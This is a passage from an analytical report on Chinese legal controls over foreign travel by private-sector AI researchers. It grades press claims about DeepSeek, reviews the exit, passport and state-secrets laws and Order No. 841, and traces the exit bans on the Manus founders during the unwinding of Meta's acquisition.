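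A better estimate is difficult without public criteria. With a rule based on rank, outsiders could count the people who hold the relevant posts. 吳 criticised the vagueness of the restrictions because it lets officials widen them as they like.

### Grading the press evidence

The grades below cover the press reports from both years. "Well supported" means a claim is probably true, though no document confirms it. "Plausible" means a claim has some direct evidence but a significant gap remains. "Unknown" means the reports give no good basis for an answer.

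| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officials advised AI leaders against visiting the United States in 2025 | Well supported | The Journal had its own sources, and later reports of stricter controls fit its account |
| Some private-sector AI staff had to report foreign trips | Well supported | The Journal and Bloomberg each reported it |
| DeepSeek limited some researchers' foreign travel in 2025 | Well supported | Three people told The Information, and Bloomberg later reported approval rules for DeepSeek staff |
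| Some AI specialists at private firms have needed official approval to travel since 2026 | Well supported | Bloomberg reported it twice, and a chip executive described a similar control |
| High-Flyer held some DeepSeek employees' passports | Plausible | The claim is specific, but all versions lead back to The Information |
| Some executives' spouses and children need approval | Plausible | Two people told Bloomberg of notices, but no other newsroom has confirmed them |
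| Officials restrict families to make sure that specialists return | Plausible | It would explain the rule on short trips, but no official has confirmed it |
| The government ordered the passport holding at DeepSeek | Unknown | The evidence is circumstantial |
| Other private AI firms hold researchers' passports | Unknown | The articles that report it appear to misstate Bloomberg's story |
| Junior researchers need approval | Unknown | Bloomberg's sources did not know how far down the ranks the rule goes |
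| How often officials refuse a trip, and what happens to people who leave without approval | Unknown | No outlet has reported a refusal rate or a penalty |
| How many specialists and relatives need approval | Unknown | The published accounts fit anything from a handful of people to thousands |

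## What Chinese law allows

Most Chinese citizens can leave the country without asking permission. Lili Song writes in *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (2022) that until the late 1970s the government generally regarded emigration by choice as a betrayal of socialism, and that travellers once needed an exit visa. China no longer requires exit visas, but its laws let officials stop particular people from leaving on a long list of grounds. If agencies now require private-sector AI researchers to get travel approval, they are either using one of those grounds or acting without one.

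Chinese legislation has three tiers. Laws passed by the National People's Congress (the national legislature) or its Standing Committee rank highest. Regulations from the State Council come next, followed by local and departmental rules. The laws on exit, passports and state secrets are in the top tier, and Order No. 841 is in the middle one. The order can therefore add detail to those laws but cannot take away a power they grant.

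### Article 12(5) and danger to national security

The main law on leaving China is the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since July 2013. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body, keeps a copy of the full Chinese text, titled *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012). Article 12 of the law lists the citizens who may not leave, such as criminal suspects and people whom a court has barred because of an unsettled lawsuit.

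Article 12(5) lets a competent department of the State Council stop people from leaving China if they "may endanger national security or interests". The person need not have broken any law, and the ban has no maximum length. Song found no authoritative definition of "endanger", "national security or interests" or the departments that can decide.

Well before the reports about AI researchers, officials had used Article 12(5) against political dissidents, independent economists, academics, and human rights lawyers and their families. In 2018, for example, they cited national security when they stopped an economist at the Unirule Institute, an independent Chinese think tank, from attending an event at Harvard.

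Exit bans are also common in ordinary disputes. In the three years before March 2019, Chinese courts imposed them on 34,000 people who had not paid court-ordered debts. Song cites a count of 178 Chinese laws and rules with provisions on exit restrictions. Officials would not need a new system to stop an AI researcher at the airport.

### Who may withhold a passport

China's passport law allows passport offices to refuse to issue a passport and certain state bodies to take one away. CECC's *Passport Law of the People's Republic of China* (2006) gives the law in Chinese and English.

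Under Article 13(7), the passport office must refuse an applicant if a competent State Council body believes that the person's departure will harm state security or cause serious losses to the state. This test is stricter than the one in Article 12(5) of the exit law, which requires only that the person *may* endanger security. Refusal may also take years to affect a researcher who already has a passport, because an adult's ordinary passport lasts ten years.

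Article 15 allows courts, prosecutors, the police, state security agencies and administrative supervision agencies to take a person's passport, but only when they need it to handle a case in which that person is involved. The list does not include private employers or the ministries that oversee technology and commerce.

Article 2 of the Passport Law forbids any organisation or individual to hold a passport illegally, but the law does not define illegal holding. High-Flyer could argue that DeepSeek's staff agreed to hand over their passports. The staff could answer that agreement means little if the alternative is losing a job. Even if the staff were right, none of the law's penalties is aimed at an employer that keeps a worker's passport. The penalties cover fraud, forgery, the sale of passports and misconduct by passport officials.

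Public officials, by contrast, must submit extra documents under Article 6 when they apply for an ordinary passport. Song explains that certain public servants and employees of state-owned firms must submit a statement of opinion from their employer, which people generally understand to mean that they need the employer's approval. Their organisations may also keep the passports afterwards and require approval for each private trip.

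Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, treat this custody of passports as a matter of internal management in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*. An official who travels without the organisation's approval, or fails to return a passport to it, will generally face internal consequences. Public officials include civil servants, managers of state-owned firms, and managers at publicly funded universities and research institutes. An engineer at Alibaba or DeepSeek would not normally be one, however important their work.

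Chinese authorities do not always follow the Passport Law. In April 2015, police in Xinjiang's Ili prefecture ordered every resident with an ordinary passport to hand it in, and threatened to cancel the passports of those who refused. They gave no reason, and Lili Song agrees with human rights lawyers that the law provided no basis for the order. The lack of a legal basis for holding private researchers' passports is therefore only weak evidence that officials have not asked companies to hold them.

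### Consent for people with access to state secrets

The State Secrets Law is the closest match in Chinese law to the travel approval that Bloomberg described. China enacted it in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and February 2024. The latest revision, which took effect on 1 May 2024, kept the law's broad definition of a state secret, according to *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), a note by the American law firm WilmerHale.

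*Law on Guarding State Secrets* (NPC Observer, 2024), a chart from a website that follows China's legislature, compares the old law with the new one. Under Article 43, secret-related personnel are people who work in posts that involve state secrets. The law sorts them into core, important and general classes. Their employers must vet them, and they must sign a promise of confidentiality.

Article 45 requires secret-related personnel to get approval from the relevant departments before leaving China. Officials must refuse if they believe the trip will harm national security or cause major losses to the state. The article covers holidays as well as business trips, and probably trips to Hong Kong, because the exit law counts travel there from the mainland as leaving. This fits the chip executive's account to Sing Tao Daily that even a trip to Hong Kong required strict approval.

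Under Article 46, people who leave a secret-related post enter a period during which they may not take a new job or go abroad in breach of the rules. The law does not say how long this period lasts. It is clearly meant to stop an engineer, for example, from resigning and immediately leaving to join a foreign competitor.

News coverage exaggerated how new these controls were. The 2010 law already required prior approval, but Zhang's South China Morning Post article, *China to tighten its state secrets law in biggest revision*, presented the requirement as part of the draft revision. The revision added an explicit restriction on foreign travel after someone leaves a secret-related post, where the old text had mentioned only employment and confidentiality. Zhang also described the rule as applying to state employees, but companies can have secret-related posts too.

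A private employee who travels without consent but leaks nothing faces mild consequences. Article 57 allows disciplinary action for breaches of the law. If the disciplinary rules do not cover someone, the secrecy authorities press the employer to deal with the matter. A leak could lead to prosecution.

The State Council revised the implementing regulations of the State Secrets Law in July 2024. The revised regulations make the head of each organisation that handles state secrets responsible for protecting them (State Council, 2024). According to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024), the revision also refined the requirements for staff before, during and after their time in posts involving state secrets. The trade publication BTW Media reports that these staff must be trained before they go abroad.

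### Whether private AI work counts as a state secret

Under Article 2 of the State Secrets Law, as Xinhua published it in 2024, information is a state secret only if it concerns national security and interests, has been classified through a legal procedure, and may be known only to a limited group for a set time. Valuable or confidential information does not automatically meet these conditions, so a company's unpublished method for training a model could be worth billions of dollars and still be only a trade secret.

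The National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), in force since 1 May 2025, sets out how to classify information. State bodies and organisations involved in state secrets compare the information with official lists for their field. Each list names the matters that are secret, their level of secrecy and who may know them. Officials are supposed to classify as little as possible.

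A private AI company could come under these rules through government or military work. The law requires companies to obtain a secrecy licence if they develop weapons or build information systems for classified use. A public body that hires a company for secret work must also sign a confidentiality agreement with it. An Alibaba engineer who worked on such a contract could well be in a secret-related post. DeepSeek's staff would not become secret-related personnel just because a local government downloaded the company's free model.

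The 2024 revision also introduced "work secrets", which are matters that are not state secrets but would cause some harm if leaked. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* concludes that the concept applies mainly to government staff. Work secrets are also a poor basis for requiring travel approval, because Article 45 covers only people in posts involving state secrets.

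Outsiders usually cannot see which information officials have classified or which posts a company has designated. Researchers in designated posts should know their status, because the State Secrets Law requires them to undergo vetting and training and sign a promise. If a restricted researcher said they had done none of these, the law would be an unlikely basis for the restriction.

### Order No. 841

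Premier Li Qiang signed Order No. 841, and the government announced it on 31 July 2026 in Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Some lawyers give an earlier date, including Mok (2026), whose *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* dates its promulgation to 22 July, probably the day Li signed it. The order took effect on 15 September.

Official and legal commentators described the order's purpose differently. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) lists tighter controls on certain departures and arrivals among its aims. Song and Guan write that the order is not meant to tighten the movement of people and that it creates no completely new approval system for leaving. The text supports them on the approval system, since ordinary travellers do not need a new permit, but it also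 gives officials more express grounds for stopping people, which is consistent with the Shanghai summary.

Article 2 requires government departments to issue public alerts about dangers abroad, such as wars, crime, natural disasters and epidemics. Border officers may try to dissuade people from visiting the most dangerous places. The private warnings about the United States in 2025 came before this system and concerned different dangers.

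Article 3 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) requires travellers to give true and lawful reasons when applying to leave. Sinocism, a newsletter about Chinese politics, provides the full text in Chinese and English translation. Immigration officers can question travellers and ask for documents and electronic data, and travellers must cooperate. If someone lies, officers can refuse to issue a travel document or stop the person from leaving.

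Article 3 makes it riskier for a researcher to hide a job interview abroad, though it does not make the interview itself unlawful. If a researcher applies for a passport to attend a conference but is really going to an interview, the article gives officers a reason to ask for the invitation and perhaps for messages about the trip. A false answer could keep the researcher at home.

**Grounds for an exit ban.** Article 4 contains three grounds, which the table sets out under descriptive names.

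| Ground | What the person must have done | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border offences | Served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Activities abroad | Broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or a provincial government once an embassy or similar body has checked the facts | Six months to three years after returning to China |
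| Technology | Broken rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No limit stated |

The technology ground, the most relevant to AI researchers, requires both a violation and a possible danger to security. Neither knowing a great deal about frontier AI nor working for DeepSeek is a violation. Song and Guan conclude that officials are not allowed to stop a person from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer.

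That conclusion is right about the technology ground, but Article 12(5) of the exit law has no such requirement. A department could decide that a leading researcher may endanger national security because of what they know from their job. Order No. 841 ranks below the exit law, so its narrower test cannot remove the broader power in Article 12(5).

Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a note from the law firm DLA Piper, points out that the technology ground sets no time limit on a ban. Bans for border offences end within three years.

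Article 4 also does not specify who must establish that a person broke the technology rules. A ban for border offences applies only to people the authorities have already punished with detention. The technology ground mentions no earlier penalty or court judgment, so the department that imposes the ban can apparently decide for itself that the person broke the rules.

### When travel becomes a technology export

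Chinese rules now treat some foreign travel by engineers as a way of exporting technology. Three other Han Kun lawyers, Chen, Duan and Xie (2026), in *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示*, connect the technology ground with Article 13 of the State Council's outbound investment regulations. Those regulations took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026).

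If China bans a technology from export, Article 13 forbids anyone to transfer it by sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training. A company that moves its engineers to Singapore to teach a new team a prohibited technique would break Article 13 even if nobody carried a document or a hard drive. The commerce ministry could then use the technology ground in Order No. 841 to stop those involved from leaving China again.

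The international law firm CMS concludes in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) that the two regulations together give officials an explicit legal basis for restricting travel in technology export cases. The firm expects Chinese companies to become more cautious about technology export deals.

Even so, not every foreign trip by an AI engineer counts as an export. Much depends on whether the engineer's knowledge falls within a controlled category, which Song and Guan advise key technical staff to check before they travel. They also advise companies to consider conversations and remote access to computer systems as well as files. A talk about a published paper is much less likely to cause trouble than a private lesson on an unpublished training method.

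Chinese officials described the technology ground as a response to past cases. A machine translation of their remarks, Zhitongcaijing's *What regulations are in place to regulate the exit management* (2026), mentions people who had illegally transferred technology overseas after leaving China. The ground applies only after someone has broken a rule. An official could not easily use it to stop a law-abiding researcher from emigrating, but could still use Article 12(5).

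Article 4 of the order allows exit bans only for border offences, technology violations or unlawful activity abroad. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, reads it more broadly than the wording supports in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026). It says the article gives a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of export rules. The general power that CISTEC describes is in the older exit law.

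### An exit ban from decision to appeal

Suppose the commerce ministry believes an engineer has given restricted designs to a foreign company. Under the exit law and Order No. 841, a ban would work as follows.

1. The ministry decides that the engineer broke an export rule, that this may endanger technological security, and that the engineer may not leave. Neither text requires it to ask a court.
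2. The ministry notifies the immigration authorities.
3. The authorities put the engineer's name and details in the border control database.
4. The ministry tells the engineer in writing about the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge the decision, unless an exception applies.
5. The engineer shows a passport at the airport, and the border officer finds the record and refuses permission to leave.
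6. The engineer can ask for administrative reconsideration, which is a review within the government, or sue in an administrative court.
7. The ministry must cancel the ban and tell the border authorities once the reason for it no longer exists.

The written notice in step 4 comes from Article 6 of Order No. 841. As written, the rule improves on past practice. Under a 1987 notice, officials were already supposed to inform people early, orally or in writing, but Song reports that most people learned of a ban only when they tried to leave. At Shanghai's Pudong airport alone, thousands of travellers found out just before boarding.

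Article 6 lets officials withhold the notice if it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or similar matters. This exception may matter more to AI researchers than the notice requirement, because a department that bans someone to protect technological security could easily decide that explaining the ban would also put security at risk. Border officers could then add little, since Article 6 limits them to passing on what the deciding authority has provided.

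Song and Guan write that officials must give the notice before they impose the restriction, but Article 6 does not clearly require this. It requires officials to notify people whom they have already decided to stop, and sets no deadline. The engineer in the example could therefore still hear about the ban at the airport without officials breaching the article's wording.

A ban is hard to challenge without knowing who imposed it, and Lili Song describes cases in which nobody would tell the banned person. Courts may also decline to examine another agency's decision. Shanghai officials refused Zhao Qinjun a passport because an internal police list named him as a fraud suspect. Zhao said nobody had charged him or even told him he was a suspect. The court upheld the refusal and said he would have to challenge his place on the list elsewhere.

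A ban on the technology ground has no fixed end date and lasts until officials accept that the danger has passed. The exit law requires them to cancel the ban at that point, but it does not require regular reviews. A researcher's knowledge of a particular model may be out of date within a few years, but officials could still argue that the person's general skill remains sensitive, and that claim seems hard to disprove.

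People who try to get around an exit ban by evading border checks or using someone else's documents face fines under Article 71 of the exit law and, in serious cases, five to ten days in detention. Criminal law allows up to a year in prison for illegal border crossings in serious circumstances, and longer if the purpose is terrorism.

### How passport holding by an employer differs

When an employer keeps an employee's passport, none of the steps above takes place. No authority makes a decision about the employee or adds a record to the border database. If the employer returns the passport, the employee can leave like anyone else.

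An employee in this position has no official decision to appeal, but could point the employer to Article 2 of the Passport Law. Reporting the passport lost to get a new one would be risky, because officials can refuse a travel document to anyone who makes a false statement.

The two controls can also overlap. An employer might return a passport for an approved business trip, and the employee might then discover an exit ban at the airport. Song and Guan make the same point about public officials, whom another authority can still ban from leaving even with their own organisation's approval.

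### Possible bases for the reported approval rule

Bloomberg reported the approval requirement in May 2026, about two months before the government published Order No. 841, so the order cannot have been the requirement's original legal basis. The most plausible candidates are secret-related status, Article 12(5), employment contracts and informal pressure. The table compares how well each would support the reported controls.

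| Basis | Could it cover researchers without access to state secrets? | Could it cover spouses and children? | Would it stop someone at the border? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret-related status | No | Only if they hold secret-related posts themselves | Possibly, but the State Secrets Law does not explain how |
| Article 12(5) | Yes, if a department sees a danger to security | Yes, if it sees a danger from the relative | Yes |
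| Employment contract | Yes | No, unless they also sign something | No |
| Informal pressure | Yes | Yes | No, unless officials also impose a ban |

Secret-related status fits some of the evidence very well. It is the only one of the four with a published rule requiring approval before travel, and it matches the chip executive's account, in which families did not need permission.

The State Secrets Law fits Bloomberg's account less well because it attaches the duty to a post, whereas Bloomberg's sources said officials chose people by their importance to the country. Officials could have reconciled the two by asking companies to designate the posts of their most important researchers, but they would still have needed some classified information to justify the designations.

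Article 12(5) could apply to anyone whom a department considered dangerous to national interests. But it authorizes bans on leaving and contains no procedure for approving trips. Officials could make it work like an approval system by banning a researcher and lifting the ban for each trip they allowed. That would be cumbersome for a large group but manageable for a few dozen founders.

A company can put travel rules in its contracts and may have good legal reasons to do so. Song and Guan recommend that technology companies check trips by core technical staff in advance and keep written records. A contract could explain the limits reported at DeepSeek in 2025, which sources attributed to company executives. It is a weaker explanation for the 2026 requirement, because Bloomberg's sources said the instructions came from government agencies.

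Informal pressure needs no legal basis. An official can tell a founder to ask before travelling, and a founder who depends on official goodwill may comply. This would fit the individual notices and the lack of published criteria. Pressure alone would not stop a determined researcher with a valid passport from leaving, but officials could keep Article 12(5) in reserve for such cases.

The family rule is the hardest to base on published law. Most spouses and children have no access to state secrets and no contract with the AI company. Song and Guan note that Order No. 841 does not automatically extend its restrictions on public officials to relatives who apply for residence or nationality abroad. Some officials must report when a spouse or child moves overseas, but this duty does not require them to get permission for a relative's holiday, and it does not normally apply to private employees.

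Article 12(5) and informal pressure are therefore the most likely explanations for the family rule. Officials have already used Article 12(5) against the families of human rights lawyers. To apply it to a researcher's ten-year-old child, they would have to argue that the child's trip endangers the national interest because it makes the parent more likely to leave. The wording is loose enough for officials to try this argument, though it stretches "endanger" well beyond its ordinary meaning.

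The private AI staff on the list are probably not all there on the same legal basis. Some may be secret-related personnel who always needed consent to travel, while others may have received an instruction with no stated legal basis. A copy of one of the notices would help settle this, especially if it cited an article of law. An account of what happened when someone tried to board a flight without approval would also help.

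### The worry about elastic terms

Critics of Order No. 841 mostly object to how much it leaves to officials. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the authorities can define security and criminal activities vaguely and easily change the definitions. The order's technology ground is similarly vague because it covers violations of export control, technology trade "or other regulations" and does not define industrial or technological security.

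The advocacy group Human Rights in China focused on bans based on activities abroad. HRIC (2026) objected that officials can impose a ban without a court, a charge or a chance for the person to mount a defence. The group asked whether attending a rally or giving an interview might count as endangering national security, since the answer could depend on an embassy report. The person would learn of the ban only after returning to China, which gives Chinese researchers working overseas a reason to hesitate before visiting home.

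The order arguably makes the system more predictable. Song and Guan point to its common procedure for carrying out bans and its duty to give reasons. The order also requires a violation for a ban on the technology ground, which Article 12(5) does not. If officials used the order instead of the older power in technology cases, researchers who obeyed the export rules would be safer from bans than before.

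Officials can use the technology ground when they have evidence of a violation and Article 12(5) when they do not, and they can withhold their reasons in both cases. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University told AFP that the restrictions "send a message" that China will act against leaks in sensitive areas. A researcher who is unsure what the rules allow may cancel a lawful trip to be safe, even if no official has forbidden it. Chong expects outsiders to learn how China applies the rules only once there are actual cases.

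## The exit bans on the founders of Manus

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country. Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, are so far the only AI founders the press has named as facing such a ban. They had moved the company from China to Singapore in 2025 and sold it to Meta that December. Chinese officials were investigating the sale when they reportedly told the two men not to leave, and about six weeks later ordered Meta to undo it.

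### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces the company's history. Xiao started a software business in Wuhan around 2015. Engineers at a later company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, reportedly built the early version of Manus, and Xiao still owned 28% of that company in early 2025. A Singapore company with a similar name, set up around 2023, became the agent's official developer.

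Manus released its agent in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by the American investment firm Benchmark. That summer it moved its headquarters to Singapore. Most of its employees in China reportedly moved too, and it laid off others, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

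On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Meta said the startup would close its remaining operations in China (Fortune, 2026). The companies never disclosed the price, which most press estimates put between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Even the lower figure is about $19 million per employee. Meta was also buying a product with more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, but a company this small is worth much less without the people who built it.

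### The inquiry and the reported bans

China's commerce ministry responded within ten days, announcing on 8 January 2026 that it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions. The ministry has not published a finding on any of these questions.

In mid-March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top planning agency, called in executives from both companies. The New York Times reported the meeting on 17 March, along with apparent limits on Manus executives leaving for Singapore, according to TBPN Digest's *China cracks down on executives linked to Meta's $2B Manus acquisition* (2026).

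The Financial Times gave a fuller account on 25 March. Three people with knowledge of the matter told the newspaper that officials had questioned Xiao and Ji about possible breaches of foreign investment rules involving the company's Chinese entities, according to OODA Loop's *China reviews $2bn Manus sale to Meta*. Officials then told the two men that they could not leave China during the review but could travel within it. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Kaur, 2026, *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country*).

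The Wall Street Journal reported in a 26 March headline that the leaders of Manus could not leave China, but according to Chambers, the article described official guidance not to leave for the time being rather than a formal exit ban. Guidance alone would not stop either man at the border. No outlet appears to have reported that either founder tried to leave and was turned back.

These reports are stronger evidence than those on DeepSeek's passports. Within ten days, three newspapers with their own reporters in the field described restrictions on executives of the same company, though some of their sources may have been the same people. Officials therefore very likely told Xiao and Ji to stay in China. Whether they also entered the men's names in the border control database is less certain. "Exit ban" is the usual name for the measure and probably the right one, but it rests on anonymous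 sources.

### How the founders came to be in China

According to Kaur's summary of the Financial Times report, the NDRC summoned Xiao and Ji to a meeting in Beijing. They may have flown in from Singapore to attend, or they may already have been in China. Metamuse, an anonymous blog, reports that they had gone back to visit family before the NDRC called them in, but it doesn't name a source, so its account is only a lead.

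If the founders travelled to Beijing for the meeting, they knew about the inquiry and chose to cooperate, perhaps because refusing seemed riskier for the company or for relatives in China. If they were visiting family, they came within officials' reach through personal ties, without any summons. The later rule on families could draw other emigrants back in the same way.

### What officials and Meta said

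Chinese officials have not confirmed the bans. When an Agence France-Presse reporter asked about them on 26 March, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). Lin did not deny the bans, and he may not have known about them, since the foreign ministry does not run investment reviews. But spokespeople also use such answers to avoid a subject.

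Chambers says the commerce ministry gave a similar reply on 2 April, but the short Xinhua and Reuters reports of that briefing do not include such a reply. In Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026), spokesperson He Yadong said the government supports companies' cross-border business if they obey Chinese law and follow the proper procedures.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone publicly defended the purchase, saying that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that Meta expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry". He thus confirmed the inquiry, but not the travel restrictions. Stone also said the Manus team was by then deeply integrated into Meta.

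### The order to undo the sale

On 27 April the NDRC announced that the office responsible for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports the decision in one sentence and gives no reasons beyond stating that it followed laws and regulations. The deal had closed four months earlier, and O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) compared undoing it to unscrambling eggs.

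Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that the decision to block Meta's acquisition of Manus was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under the 2021 review rules. Nobody can appeal such a decision, either to a court or within the government.

An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so it is not obvious why Chinese investment law applied. Chambers reconstructs the likely reasoning:

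1. Chinese law defines foreign investment as investment activity in China that a foreign investor carries out "directly or indirectly".
2. The decision refers to the Manus "project" and not to shares in the Singapore company. Officials apparently saw the Beijing research, the move abroad and the sale as one continuous undertaking.
3. The sale gave a foreign buyer control of that undertaking, so officials could treat it as an indirect investment in China and review it.
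4. If a review finds a danger to national security after a deal has closed, the rules require the parties to restore the situation that existed before the investment.

This is one lawyer's reading of a decision issued without explanation, and outsiders also have to infer Beijing's motives. Fortune reported that when the authorities announced the review, they noted that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI*, a state-media commentary, called the decision unusual in its timing and force and pointed to intense international competition in AI. Chambers suggests that officials wanted to stop teams from building a product with Chinese resources, moving the company abroad and selling it to a large American company.

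### The separation

Meta had barred Manus staff from its internal data systems since the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reported that Meta had told its staff to phase out Manus and that the founders were seeking $1 billion for a buyback. A week later, two people told The Information that early Chinese backers planned to pay the full $2 billion, according to Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*.

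Manus confirmed the separation in a note to users on 11 August. It said it would delete some users' data dating from 29 December onwards, the period of Meta's ownership, and gave them until 23 August to make copies. Manus cited "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" without naming China.

Benchmark, the largest shareholder before Meta's purchase, did not take part in the buyback. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reports, citing a person close to Manus, that the Chinese technology group Tencent acquired Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder. If so, the order left Manus under stronger Chinese ownership than before the sale.

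By 1 September Manus was operating independently again, with Xiao, Ji and a third member of the founding team, Zhang Tao, back in control, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

The table shows the kind of evidence behind each step.

| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Manus announces that it is joining Meta | Company statement |
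| 8 January 2026 | The commerce ministry announces an assessment | Official statement |
| Mid-March 2026 | The NDRC questions Xiao and Ji | Anonymous sources |
| Mid-March 2026 | Officials tell the two men not to leave China | Anonymous sources |
| 27 April 2026 | The review office prohibits the deal and orders the parties to undo it | Official decision |
| Early June 2026 | Meta cuts Manus staff off from its data systems | Press reports |
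| 11 August 2026 | Manus tells users that it is leaving Meta | Company statement |
| By 12 August 2026 | Former investors buy Manus back, and Tencent becomes the largest shareholder | Press report, with the investors' names from an anonymous source |
| By 1 September 2026 | Manus operates independently under its founders | Press report |

### Whether the bans have ended

There appears to be no public report that China has lifted the bans, and no official or company statement gives an end date. AFP's August story, which VermögensZentrum reprinted as *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, mentioned the reported restrictions but did not say they had ended. Xiao and Ji's return as heads of the company does not show whether the bans have ended, because they could run a Singapore business from Beijing by video call.

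If officials imposed the bans only for the review, the reason for them should have ended by September at the latest. Officials may have lifted them quietly, and the founders would have little to gain by announcing it. But Chinese exit bans can last for years without a criminal charge. Song describes the case of Daniel Hsu, an American citizen whom China barred from leaving in 2017 and allowed to leave in November 2021, shortly before a meeting between President Biden and President Xi. Two other Americans, Cynthia and Victor Liu, waited three years to leave. A photograph of Xiao or Ji at a public event in Singapore would be better evidence than anything published so far.

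### How the bans gave Beijing leverage

By March 2026 Chinese officials had little direct control over the sale, because the buyer was in the United States, the company was in Singapore and the money had presumably changed hands. But they did have authority over two people in Beijing whose cooperation both the inquiry and Meta needed.

The bans kept the founders available for questioning. Xiao had owned a large share of the Beijing company that officials were asking about, and probably knew better than anyone how its work had passed to the Singapore company. From Singapore, Xiao could have answered through lawyers or not at all. Fortune noted that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving when they may face an investigation, so keeping the founders available could have been the bans' only purpose.

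Even a ban with a routine purpose would have pressured both sides of the deal. Meta had paid for a team whose chief executive and chief scientist could no longer travel to its offices. The founders had a strong personal reason to want a settlement. The Financial Times reported that Manus was looking for law firms and consultancies to help resolve the matter.

The timing fits this explanation. Chambers notes that the review rules let the parties change or withdraw an investment before officials reach a decision. The bans came about six weeks before the order, when a voluntary withdrawal would have spared Beijing from issuing one. If officials hoped the bans would lead to a withdrawal, they did not get one in time.

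The bans may have been more useful after the order. Meta could return the shares and delete the data, but if Xiao and Ji had kept working for Meta in California, the restored Manus would have been a much weaker company. Because they could not leave China, they had less reason to stay with Meta and more reason to help with a buyback.

The record shows at most that the bans gave Beijing leverage and that Beijing got what it wanted. It does not prove that the bans caused the result. Nobody has reported that officials offered to let the founders leave in exchange for undoing the sale. Meta may have had its own commercial reasons to comply, and the founders might have wanted their company back anyway once Meta began to phase it out.

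Briefly's *China bars executives at Meta-owned AI company from leaving country* describes this as the first time Beijing had used exit bans on executives in an investigation to obstruct a multibillion-dollar deal with an American technology company.

### Leverage compared with leak prevention

The travel approvals and passport holding reported elsewhere are meant to keep know-how in China. The Manus bans were poorly suited to that purpose because most of the know-how had already left. The bans kept two men in Beijing, but their colleagues in Singapore also knew how the agent worked. The team had worked abroad since the summer of 2025, and Meta had owned the company for more than two months when the NDRC called in its executives.

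Officials did consider technology leaks, since export control was on the commerce ministry's list in January. But the only decision they published concerned foreign investment. It is unclear whether Manus used any technology that China restricts. For example, China's export catalogue covers some AI interaction interfaces, but only those designed specifically for Chinese or for minority languages. Chambers found no public evidence that Manus's technology falls under the catalogue.

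The bans could still prevent future leaks by frightening other founders. Experts quoted in Table.Media's *Meta's acquisitions* (2026) saw them as a warning to potential imitators. In NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026), Dylan Loh said of the blocked sale that Beijing wanted to signal closer scrutiny in areas such as AI to prevent the loss of talent, technology, data and capital.

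How long the bans last would help show which of these purposes they serve. A ban imposed for an inquiry should end with it, but one meant to contain know-how could last as long as the know-how is valuable. If Xiao and Ji still cannot leave China now that Manus is independent, officials are probably worried about more than the sale.

### What other founders and researchers can infer

The case shows that moving a company abroad does not protect founders who go back to China. Entrepreneur's *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again* notes that relocating did not free the company from every regulatory claim. Manus had a Singapore headquarters and an American owner, and planned to keep no office in China, but officials could still restrict its two leading figures once they were in Beijing. A founder in a similar position might reasonably stay away until a sale is safely finished, or leave China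 before the company has anything worth selling.

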